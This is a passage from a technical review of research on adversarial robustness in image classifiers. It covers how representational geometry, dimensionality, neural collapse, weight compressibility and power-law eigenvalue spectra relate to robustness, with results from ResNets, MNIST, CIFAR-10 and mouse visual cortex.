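Model stitching tests this directly. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) joined the first layers of one trained ResNet-18 to the last layers of another through an affine layer, which computes weighted sums and adds constants. They trained only this affine layer. If the combined network performs well, the first network's representation contains the information the second needs, and an affine transformation is enough to convert it into a form the second can use.

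With a connecting layer trained for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, robust and standard networks worked together wherever they were joined. The combined network's clean accuracy was between those of the two originals. So the two kinds of network are compatible for ordinary classification, despite their low CKA.

Robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, was much harder to preserve. Joining two robust networks this way often removed most of their robustness, and so did joining a robust network to itself. In the second case the representations are identical, so the loss must come from training the connecting layer on clean images. Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained that layer adversarially as well:

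| First layers from | Last layers from | Is robustness preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network | Another robust network | Yes, wherever they make the join |
| Standard network | Robust network | Partly, and only if the join is very early |
| Robust network | Standard network | Yes, if the join is near the output |

A robust network can therefore use the last few layers of a standard one and stay robust. Inverting such a combined network still produced images that resembled the originals. Robustness depends much more on the earlier and middle layers. This roughly fits the CLIP result, although the robust CLIP models started from the standard model's weights, which probably made their later blocks easier to swap.

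Balogh and Jelasity think the last layers are interchangeable because both kinds of network have already grouped the images by class by then. To test this, they joined a CIFAR-10 network to one trained on SVHN's house numbers and trained the connecting layer on the first network's task. The last layers were still interchangeable. Animal photographs and house numbers share few useful features, so successfully connecting two networks near the output is weak evidence that they represent the same features. The failures in earlier layers are more informative, though a more flexible connecting layer might have succeeded where an affine one did not.

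### How far do attacks move a representation?

The networks discussed so far differ in architecture, training data and training recipe. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) kept these fixed and varied only the attack used in training. They trained 48 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three were standard networks. The other 45 were adversarially trained, one for each combination of three kinds of attack, five attack budgets and three random seeds.

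They attacked 1,000 test images and compared each image's clean and attacked representations in the penultimate layer. **Displacement** is the average distance between the two, divided by the median distance between pairs of clean images. **Neighbour recovery** is the share of attacked points whose ten nearest clean points include their own clean version. **Maximum mean discrepancy** compares the clean and attacked points as two distributions, without pairing each attacked point with its clean version.

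For each of the five budgets, the study compared three kinds of robust network with the standard one under three attacks, averaging results over seeds. In all 45 comparisons, the attack moved the robust network's representations no further than the standard network's.

The order of the three defences was less clear, because ranking them by accuracy and by geometry seemed to give opposite results. When the researchers tested each network on the attack it was trained on, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. But averaged over all three attacks, those networks had the largest displacement and the lowest neighbour recovery from the medium budget (8/255) upwards. The FGSM-trained networks had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery.

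The attacks explain most of this. All three take one step using the loss gradient $g$, but they scale it differently:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_{\ell_2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta_{\ell_\infty} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack both limit the change to each pixel to the same ε. FGSM changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, while the ℓ∞ attack does so only where the gradient is largest. If the loss were linear with gradient $g$, FGSM would raise it by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ and the ℓ∞ attack by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2^2/\|g\|_\infty$, which is never larger and usually much smaller. After clipping to valid pixel values, FGSM perturbations were about four times as long in ℓ2 norm as those from the ℓ∞ attack.

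The table gives accuracy at the second-largest budget, where ε is 16/255 for FGSM and ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2.

| Training | Clean | FGSM attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.3% | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| FGSM | 90.7% | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| ℓ2 | 91.6% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 90.9% | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |
| *Average ℓ2 length of perturbation* | – | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

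On its own attack, the ℓ∞-trained network loses 8.8 points of accuracy, compared with 18.6 for the FGSM-trained network and 22.0 for the ℓ2-trained one. But the ℓ∞ attack lowers even the standard network's accuracy by only 12.7 points. Under every attack, the ℓ∞-trained network is the least accurate of the three defences at every budget from 8/255 up. So when all networks face the same attack, accuracy and geometry both indicate that ℓ∞ training is the weakest defence. Ismalej and colleagues also attribute the reversal to the choice of attack, and suggest that future work match the actual size of perturbations.

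Accuracy and displacement still give different estimates of how much a defence helps. Under FGSM at the largest budget, ℓ∞ training gave about a quarter of the accuracy benefit of FGSM training but more than half of the reduction in displacement. Displacement changes gradually, while accuracy changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary, so a defence can reduce displacement considerably without preventing many misclassifications.

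The distances in the main results also depend on how the activations were processed. The researchers compressed the 64 activations into a three-dimensional embedding, meant to preserve the arrangement of the points, and measured distances there. With the standard network under FGSM at 16/255, neighbour recovery was 24.7% in the embedding but 87.4% in the original 64 dimensions. For the FGSM-trained network, it was 99.3% in the original dimensions. The robust network does better either way, but the embedding makes the attack on the standard network look far more disruptive than it was.

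All the attacks took a single step, in training and in testing. A network can resist one-step attacks and still fail against multi-step attacks such as PGD, so the FGSM-trained networks might lose their lead under a stronger attack. The small training set may explain why most of the robust networks had higher clean accuracy than the standard one, the reverse of the usual result on CIFAR-10. The researchers plan to repeat the measurements with convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

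## Does robust training use more dimensions or fewer?

Adversarial training could also change how many directions a network's representations fill. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, found that a robust network needed almost twelve times as many principal components as a standard one. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that robust training lowers effective dimensionality, but this describes a network's weights, not its representations, so the two results are compatible. However, another measurement of representations shows almost none of the difference that Ramesh and colleagues found.

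### 12 components against 143

Ramesh and colleagues mainly studied how to choose training images, but in a supporting experiment they compared a standard and a robust ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10. They counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the 512-dimensional penultimate layer and found 12 for the standard network and 143 for the robust one. They conclude that adversarial training uses more of a network's capacity, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks need to be larger.

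The robust network was trained with TRADES at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. According to the listed settings, the standard network also trained for longer (300 epochs, against 100 for TRADES) and with a penalty on large weights that was 2.5 times stronger. Ramesh and colleagues do not say whether they used training or test images, or whether they repeated the measurement with other networks.

### What effective dimensionality measures

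Khachaturov and Mullins start from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, computed on test data. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_i$, the effective dimensionality is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

where $z$ is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than $z$ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds nearly 0. The result is roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights would noticeably change the loss.

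The final layer shows how this can move in the opposite direction to a count of principal components. For a classifier with two classes and weights $w$ on the representation $\phi$, the Hessian with respect to $w$ is

$$H = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^\top\big]$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of one of the classes. Suppose that $\phi$ has mean zero, that $z = 1$, and that the classifier gives its chosen class a probability of about 89% on every image, so that $p(1-p) = 0.1$.

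| | Variances of the activations | 95% count | Hessian eigenvalues | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 1000, 10, 10 | 1 | 100, 1, 1 | 1.99 |
| Network D | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.27 |

Network D has more dimensions by the 95% count but fewer by effective dimensionality. The 95% count depends only on how the variance is divided among directions, while effective dimensionality depends on the size of each eigenvalue relative to $z$. In a full network, the Hessian also covers the weights of every earlier layer, so it is even less closely related to the penultimate representation.

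The training methods differ as well. The reductions of 19% to 31% that Khachaturov and Mullins report come from adding adversarial weight perturbation, not from plain adversarial training. This technique trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly in the worst direction. On its own, it lowered effective dimensionality by 24.0% in a ResNet-18 and by 23.2% and 19.1% in two WideResNets. With extra training data, the reductions were 29.3%, 30.4% and 31.3%. Because the technique directly flattens the loss around the weights, we expect it to lower a Hessian-based measure regardless of what happens to the activations.

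Khachaturov and Mullins found a correlation between effective dimensionality and robustness, but they say they have not shown that it is causal. Among the networks trained with these methods, a linear fit explained at least 73% of the variation in relative robustness after they removed outliers. The trend was weaker among ordinary pretrained networks, except for ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on CIFAR. The AutoAttack results for the pretrained networks are hard to interpret because the researchers counted an image as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would meet that standard half the time.

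### Neural collapse

A standard network's low count has a likely explanation in **neural collapse**, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It appears when training continues well after the network has learned to label every training image correctly:

- The representations of each class gather at a single point, the class mean.
- Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96°.
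- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's label for an image becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Ten centred class means span only nine dimensions, so complete collapse would give nine equal eigenvalues and no variance in the other 503 dimensions of a ResNet-18's penultimate layer. Eight components would hold 88.9% of the variance, so reaching 95% would take all nine. Without centring, the overall mean would add a tenth dimension.

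Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether robust networks collapse too. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG networks for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. The standard networks collapsed on clean training images. Random noise about as large as an attack hardly disturbed this arrangement, but PGD attacks moved each representation from its own class mean to close to the direction of a wrong class's mean.

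The networks trained adversarially with PGD eventually labelled every clean and attacked training image correctly. The representations of both kinds of image then collapsed towards the same ten class means, although those of the attacked images were more spread out. So when PGD training fits the data fully, it leads to much the same simple arrangement as standard training.

Networks trained with TRADES, by contrast, did not collapse. The TRADES loss adds the ordinary loss on clean images to a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image. Su and colleagues drove both terms close to zero, but the remaining variability within classes was about ten times that of the PGD-trained networks, and the class means did not approach equal angles. Since TRADES networks are robust, collapse is not necessary for robustness.

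All of this concerns training images. On test images, the standard networks did not collapse, and the robust ones were even further from it.

### Does collapse explain the 12 and the 143?

A count of 12 is close to the 9 that complete collapse would give, so the standard network had probably collapsed to a large extent. The 143 came from TRADES, the method that did not produce collapse for Su and colleagues. The large gap may therefore reflect TRADES more than robustness in general.

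Underfitting may contribute, because 100 epochs is a short run for robust training. But it can't fully explain why TRADES networks don't collapse, because the ones Su and colleagues trained had fitted their training data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to count components throughout training for both PGD and TRADES, on training and test images separately.

The measurements of collapse also don't translate directly into a count of components. Su and colleagues measure variability within classes as

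$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_W\big)$$

where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes and † denotes the pseudo-inverse. This quantity includes only the within-class variance in the nine dimensions that the class means span. Variance in the other 503 directions doesn't affect it, but it does affect the 95% count.

The 95% count can also make a small difference look large. Suppose the nine class-mean directions share most of the variance equally, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 503 directions. If the nine directions hold 94.97% of the variance, the 95% count is 12. If they hold 93.2%, the count is about 143, because each of the other directions adds so little. The participation ratio would hardly change, rising from 10.0 to 10.4. In a real network, the remaining variance would not be spread evenly, so the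 true difference in the nine directions' share is probably larger than in this example. A participation ratio for the same two networks would show whether they differ in their main directions or only in the low-variance ones.

### An independent count

Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison five years earlier in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*. They also used ResNet-18s, and counted how many components account for 99% of the variance over the CIFAR-10 test set. They trained the robust networks with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The last row of the table is their own method, AFD.

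| Training | Components for 99% of variance | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 75 | 36.1% |
| Adversarial, with TRADES | 70 | 43.5% |
| AFD | 12 | 37.3% |

The standard and TRADES networks both need 70 components for 99% of the variance, although the standard network has no robustness and the TRADES network is the most robust of the four. Explaining 95% of the variance can't take more components than explaining 99%, so this TRADES network needs at most 70 for 95%, less than half of the 143 that Ramesh and colleagues found. The standard networks' counts of 12 and 70 could both be right, since their thresholds differ. Differences in the images, the length of training or the normalisation of activations might explain the disagreement over TRADES.

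On other datasets, the direction of the change depended on the method. On CIFAR-100, standard training gave 376 components, PGD gave 440 and TRADES gave 339. On MNIST, the counts were 9, 9 and 14, in the same order. There is no consistent evidence that robust training raises or lowers the number of components.

Measures of something other than the whole cloud of images can change differently again. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022), for example, took a local measure of the directions in which a ResNet-50's activations move when an ImageNet photograph undergoes small augmentations. This measure, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It fell slightly as the training budget rose, mostly in the early layers. Salvatore and colleagues also found lower dimensions in more robust networks,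 but for sets of images in pixel space.

### Does forcing a low rank make a network robust?

Comparing trained networks can't show whether the number of dimensions affects robustness, because training changes many things at once. Some researchers have therefore tried to lower the rank of the representations directly.

*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2018) added a penalty to ordinary training on clean images. An auxiliary matrix with a rank of at most 100 maps each activation vector to an approximation of itself, and the penalty grows with the error. The network can reduce the penalty by keeping its activations in a low-dimensional subspace. Another term keeps the length of each activation vector near 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the error by shrinking all its activations towards zero. The network does not use the auxiliary matrix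 to make predictions.

The standard networks already had an effective rank of about 10, as expected under collapse without centring. The penalty removed most of the small amount of variance outside those directions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, for networks with the penalty applied before the final layer.

| Network | Budget | Standard, attacked directly | Low-rank, attacked directly | Low-rank, on examples made for the standard network |
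|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 26.7% | 31.3% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 20/255 | 2.3% | 15.7% | 23.6% |

The direct attack failed on the low-rank ResNet-50. The network's accuracy hardly fell when the budget rose from 8/255 to 20/255, and examples made for a different network fooled it more often than examples made for it. An attacker who knows the network could also use those transferred examples, so its robust accuracy at 20/255 is at most 20.6%. Sanyal and colleagues included the transfer test because they suspected that an attacker might not be able to get useful gradients from low-rank networks.

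Standard networks usually keep almost no accuracy at 8/255, so the standard ResNet-50's 31.0% shows that the attack was weak. The ResNet-18 results don't show this sign of a weak attack, but the gain at 8/255 is under five points. Adding a second penalty in an earlier layer raised accuracy to 37.6%.

Sanyal and colleagues also limited the rank directly, by replacing the penalty with a bottleneck layer of the same maximum rank at the same point in the network. To succeed half the time, attacks had to add about twice as much noise against ResNet-18s with the penalty as against a standard network, but no more than standard against those with the bottleneck. The researchers' explanation is that the bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training and the penalty does not. Limiting the rank was not enough by itself, so the experiment shows that adding the penalty made the networks harder to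 fool with these attacks, but it does not show that lower rank was the cause.

AFD, Bashivan and colleagues' method, lowers the dimension as a side effect. It trains a second network to distinguish clean representations from attacked ones, and trains the main network to make them indistinguishable. The table in the paper's appendix gives 12 components for AFD on CIFAR-10, although the main text gives 9. AFD was more accurate than TRADES under PGD (59.4% versus 53.3%) but less accurate under AutoAttack, so lower dimension seemed to go with more robustness only under PGD.

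*Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) supports the opposite view, attributing vulnerability to low-rank penultimate representations. It argues that when cross-entropy training produces such representations, it can leave them very close to the decision boundary, so a small change to the representation flips the label. In a test with two CIFAR-10 classes, the penultimate representations had rank 2.

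*Parseval Networks* (2017) describes a defence that limits how much each layer can amplify its input. The defence made representations higher-dimensional. In a fully connected network, 99% of the variance occupied about 81% of the available dimensions in the third layer and 56% in the fourth. With another training method that also improved robustness, it occupied only 0.4% in the same layers. So robustness can improve with very different numbers of dimensions in use.

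### How low-rank weights create sensitive directions

The rank of the weight matrices raises a separate question. A low-rank weight matrix limits the rank of the weighted sums it produces, but not of the activations that follow. Sanyal and colleagues give a simple example, in which setting the negative entries to zero turns a rank-1 matrix into one of rank 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

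*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose weights are easy to compress because a few singular values or a few neurons dominate each layer. Two 100 × 100 weight matrices can differ in how much they amplify a perturbation even if the squared singular values of each add up to 100. A matrix with a hundred singular values of 1 can't lengthen any perturbation, but one with four singular values of 5 and the rest zero can make a perturbation five times longer if an attacker finds any one of the four corresponding directions.

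Barsbey and colleagues express this as a bound on the largest singular value:

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

Here $h$ is the width of the layer, and $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The $k$ largest singular values make up a share $1-\epsilon$ of the sum of all of them, and $\beta$ measures how far the $k$-th falls below the first. The bound rises as $k$ gets smaller. For the two example matrices it is 1 and 25, which is exact for the first and loose for the second. An upper bound can't prove that a network is vulnerable, but in a small network with layers of different ranks, the resulting bound on the whole network correlated at 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack.

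The experiments give stronger evidence of a causal effect. In a one-hidden-layer network trained on MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues gradually made the weights more compressible while holding $\|W\|_F$ fixed. Accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions, and they moved the representations further relative to their length. The overall size of the weights stayed the same, so it can't explain the loss of robustness, but the intervention might still have changed which features the network learned.

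More compressible weights also reduced robustness in ResNet-18s and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Compressibility made fully connected networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one perturbation works on many images. Increasing the overall size of the weights made those networks easier to attack image by image, but no more vulnerable to universal examples. Adversarial training raised robustness at every level of compressibility, but the more compressible networks were still less robust.

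These results are consistent with a small benefit from low-rank activations. A penalty on activations can suppress directions an attack would otherwise use, whereas concentrating the same total weight in a few directions makes the layer amplify those directions more. In both cases, robustness depends on how far an attack can move the representation relative to its distance from the decision boundary, and the number of dimensions doesn't determine either distance.

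## Does the rate of eigenvalue decay determine robustness?

A count of components gives little information about how quickly variance falls from one component to the next. Neuroscientists have proposed that this rate, the exponent α in $\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$, affects whether a small change to an image can greatly change its representation. The idea comes from recordings in mice, and several groups have since tested it in artificial networks.

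### A power law in the mouse brain

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while showing them 2,800 photographs. The variance of the $n$-th principal component of the responses was roughly proportional to $1/n$, with a measured exponent of 1.04. This power law persisted when the researchers whitened the images to remove the photographs' own power-law spectrum.

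They interpret the exponent as a compromise between information and robustness. Neurons carry the most information when their responses are uncorrelated, which makes the spectrum flat. When many neurons share the same signal, the spectrum is steeper, and the code is less affected by noise or by the failure of individual neurons.

The mathematical part of the argument sets a limit on how flat the spectrum can be. Suppose the stimuli vary in $d$ independent ways and the number of neurons goes to infinity. For the responses to be a smooth function of the stimulus, the eigenvalues must decay faster than

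$$n^{-(1 + 2/d)}$$

The threshold for α is 2 when $d = 2$ and 1.1 when $d = 20$, and it approaches 1 as $d$ grows. The theory therefore predicts larger exponents for simpler sets of stimuli, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed this in mice.

### Where the threshold comes from

We can derive the threshold for a simple code in which each principal component responds to the stimuli as a wave. In $d$ dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to $k$ grows as $k^d$, so the $n$-th wave has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. A wave's mean squared slope is proportional to its variance times its squared frequency. Adding up all the components gives

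$$\sum_n \lambda_n\, n^{2/d} = \sum_n n^{2/d - \alpha}$$

This sum is finite only if $\alpha > 1 + 2/d$. Otherwise, the fine-grained waves together have an infinite slope, even though each has little variance, so tiny changes to the stimulus dominate the response.

A real network has finitely many neurons, so the sum is finite for any α, and α affects only its size. The table gives the participation ratio and the sum for 1,000 components divided by the total variance.

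| α | Participation ratio | Relative squared slope, $d = 2$ | Relative squared slope, $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 510 | 341 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 34 | 134 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.1 |

With two-dimensional stimuli, raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the squared slope by a factor of about 30. With 20 dimensions, roughly the intrinsic dimension estimated earlier for CIFAR-10 images of one class, the same change lowers it by only a quarter. This is because the thousandth wave has only about 1.4 times the frequency of the first, so shifting variance between them barely changes the slope. Real networks don't have to encode images as waves, but the example shows that crossing the threshold can have little effect in a network of ordinary size.

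The theorem also shows only that slow decay rules out a smooth code, not that fast decay guarantees one. For example, a single neuron that outputs 1 for every cat and −1 for everything else has one non-zero eigenvalue, the fastest decay possible, yet its output jumps at the boundary between cats and other images. And the sum above is an average over stimuli and directions, while an attacker looks for the worst direction at one particular image.

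### Training networks to have a 1/n spectrum

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested whether a brain-like spectrum makes a network more robust. They added a penalty to ordinary training on clean MNIST digits. For a layer with $N$ neurons, the penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n \ge 10}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)\right]$$

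where β sets its strength and $\gamma_n$ is a target proportional to $1/n$, scaled to equal the layer's actual tenth eigenvalue at $n = 10$. The second term adds an extra cost for eigenvalues above the target, because the theory treats slow decay as the greater danger. Leaving out the factor $\beta/N$, an eigenvalue at twice its target costs 2 and one at half its target costs 0.25. The penalty doesn't constrain the first nine eigenvalues, which would hold about 35% of the variance in an exact $1/n$ spectrum of 2,000 dimensions.

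In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, the regularised spectrum followed $1/n$ closely. The network was much more robust than an unregularised one against FGSM and 40-step PGD, although Nassar and colleagues say it fell far short of the best defences of the time.

The regularised network also had a much higher effective dimension, measured by the number of components needed to hold 90% of the variance. So the penalty probably slowed the decay of the spectrum. If so, the smoothness theorem can't explain the gain in robustness, because it only rules out spectra that decay too slowly. An exponent of exactly 1 is below the theorem's threshold for every finite $d$, but Nassar and colleagues chose it because they assumed that $d$ for MNIST is large enough for the difference not to matter.

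They then tested the theory on deeper networks. The theory concerns only the overall mapping from stimulus to response, so a $1/n$ spectrum in the last hidden layer should be enough for robustness, regardless of what happens in the earlier layers.

To test this, they whitened the second of three hidden layers in a fully connected network. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which flattens the eigenvalue spectrum. The network became less robust. Adding the penalty to the last hidden layer gave that layer a $1/n$ tail but did not restore robustness.

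The experiment shows that the last layer's exponent is not sufficient for robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the middle layer's exponent. Whitening stretches each direction in inverse proportion to its standard deviation. If an attack can move the representation slightly along a low-variance direction, whitening magnifies that movement. Whitening loses no information, so the next layer could learn to undo the stretching, but ordinary training doesn't push it to do so if the low-variance directions help to predict the label.

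Without whitening, a penalty on the last hidden layer alone had no effect on the fully connected network's robustness, while a penalty on all three layers improved it. In a small convolutional network, penalising the last hidden layer worked about as well as penalising every layer.

Nassar and colleagues also compared their method with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient penalty gave better robustness to attacks, but the spectra did not follow $1/n$, so a $1/n$ spectrum is not necessary for robustness either.

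### Robust ImageNet networks and macaque cortex

Kong and colleagues instead measured exponents in networks that were already robust. They compared two adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard versions of the same architectures. One was a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and the other was a ResNet-18 trained with an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.5/255.

Across the layers of both architectures, the robust network had a slightly higher exponent. Its exponent was also higher when the researchers included the leading components in the fit. But the robust networks' exponents were well below 1, while the team measured an exponent close to 1 in macaque visual cortex. They caution that they recorded only 166 macaque neurons, compared with about 10,000 neurons in the mouse study.

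An extended comparison covered 40 networks, 26 standard and 14 robust. Each network's exponent came from the layer that best predicted the macaque recordings. The correlation between this exponent and accuracy under attack was 0.362 (p = 0.022), so the exponent accounts for about 13% of the variation. This weak relationship did not hold when the layers were selected with a different regression method. The results were more consistent between networks of the same architecture, where the robust version generally had the higher exponent.

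Two other properties correlated more strongly with robustness in the same 40 networks: how closely the artificial neurons' preferred spatial frequencies matched those of macaque neurons (0.544), and how well the network predicted the macaque recordings (0.772). Adversarial training may change all of these at once. Kong and colleagues propose that standard networks devote more variance to fine detail, which would both lower the exponent and make the networks easier to attack.

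Part of the gap between networks and brains may come from how researchers treat spatial positions. A convolutional layer applies the same filters across an image, so its activations form a grid with several channels at each position. According to *Investigating power laws in neural network models of visual cortex*, the exponent α is at least 1 when researchers compare channels or look at a single position, but it can be much lower when they treat every channel at every position as a separate neuron. The study also found that networks with lower exponents were better models of visual cortex, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that matching the brain generally means raising α.

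### Trying other exponents

Nassar and colleagues tested only one target. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, trained similar networks with a range of targets. Their penalty is simpler:

$$\beta\,\lvert \alpha - \alpha_{\text{target}} \rvert$$

where α is the layer's measured exponent. The table gives the exponents that worked best.

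| Network | Data | Best α for clean accuracy | Best α under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | MNIST | About 3 | Higher values were better |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | MNIST | About 2–3 | About 2 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | Lower values | No clear peak |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Below 1 | About 3 |

In fully connected networks, exponents well above the mouse value gave the most robustness. On CIFAR-10, the best exponent for clean accuracy differed from the best one for robustness. Gerum and colleagues conclude that α near 1 is not a general optimum. They suggest that a network's exponent may move towards 1 when the network learns a task well, without causing the good performance. The brain may need more dimensions than these networks because it handles many tasks instead of one.

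The results for networks with one hidden layer are the best evidence that α has some causal effect on robustness. With a weak penalty, these networks were more robust than the baseline when the penalty had raised their exponent, but not when their exponent matched the baseline's. This is an incomplete control because a penalty does almost nothing when its target is the exponent a network already has, so the comparison can't show what else an active penalty changes.

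The penalties seem to change more than the rate of eigenvalue decay. Stronger penalties generally made the fully connected networks more robust. In the convolutional network on MNIST, the strength of the penalty affected accuracy under PGD, but no exponent stood out. The two teams also probably moved the spectrum in opposite directions. Nassar and colleagues' penalty raised the dimension and Gerum and colleagues' higher targets lowered it, yet both made fully connected networks more robust on MNIST. Both penalties may work partly by making the network less sensitive to its input, whatever the exponent.

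The PGD results may also overstate robustness. The usual ℓ∞ attack steps by the sign of the gradient, but the formulas printed in both papers multiply the gradient itself by 0.01. Over 40 steps, a pixel can therefore move by at most 0.4 times the largest gradient at that pixel, so a network with small gradients could resist the attack without being robust. FGSM avoids this problem because it uses only the sign, but it takes a single step. Gerum and colleagues' budget on CIFAR-10 was also small, at 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

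### A two-part spectrum in artificial networks

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) found that one exponent was not enough to describe their networks. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. One group was trained with ordinary backpropagation, and the other with a new method that trains one layer at a time.

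The new method sets a target for the distance between images of different classes relative to the distance between images of the same class. It also trains each hidden layer to support classification through a fixed set of random output weights. After all the hidden layers are trained, it trains a final classifier on their representations.

In both groups, the eigenvalue spectrum of every hidden layer had two straight sections on logarithmic axes. The second section decayed more slowly in the networks trained by backpropagation, which were also less robust to FGSM and random noise. Ren and colleagues attribute their lower robustness to this slower decay.

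Their results agree with those of Kong and colleagues on the direction of the relationship but don't show that the tail causes the robustness. The new method directly controls how the classes are arranged, and it trains the layers separately. Either change could improve robustness and make the tail steeper as a side effect. The main comparison also didn't test robustness against PGD or any other multi-step attack.

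### Limiting sensitivity directly

In *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) use another kind of "spectral regularisation", which doesn't involve α. They penalise the largest singular value of each hidden layer's weight matrix to limit how much the layer can amplify a perturbation.

They start from a lower bound on the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes an image's label. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the penultimate representation. For perturbations up to some length $R$, the bound is

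$$\Delta_x \ \ge\ \frac{\cos\theta_x\, \|\Phi(x)\|}{\max_{\|x' - x\| \le R} \|\nabla \Phi(x')\|}$$

Here $\theta_x$ is the angle between the representation and the difference of the final weights for the correct and wrong classes. The denominator is the most the representation can move per unit change in the image, anywhere within distance $R$. With a representation of length 10, a cosine of 0.5 and a denominator of 5, an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 1.

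The exact denominator would be expensive to compute during training. Yang and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the weights:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \sigma_{\max}^2(W_l)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W_l)$ is the largest singular value of layer $l$ and γ sets the strength. The product of these singular values limits how sensitive the representation can be, provided that the activation function's slope is never above 1. The sum leaves out the final layer $L$, because people who reuse a network for another task usually replace that layer.

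They tested the penalty on MNIST with a network that had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons. For 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted label. The sizes they found are upper bounds, as is measured robust accuracy. The penalty increased the average size more than a similar penalty that included the final layer, and it reduced clean accuracy less. When they discarded the final layer and trained a new, unregularised classifier on the same representations, the improvement in robustness remained and clean accuracy was no lower than without the penalty.

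This method targets the quantity that an attack exploits. It is also consistent with Barsbey and colleagues' finding that a network is easier to fool when a few large singular values dominate its weights. The eigenvalue decay exponent of the activations can reflect this sensitivity only indirectly.

### How reliable are the exponents?

Even the original estimate of the mouse exponent now looks unreliable. Neural recordings are noisy, so Stringer and colleagues used cross-validated PCA, which compares responses to two showings of the same image to separate signal from noise. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024), the preprint of the reanalysis mentioned earlier, showed that this method is biased. It measures the signal along the principal components of signal and noise combined, and strong noise can turn those components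 away from the directions in which the signal varies most.

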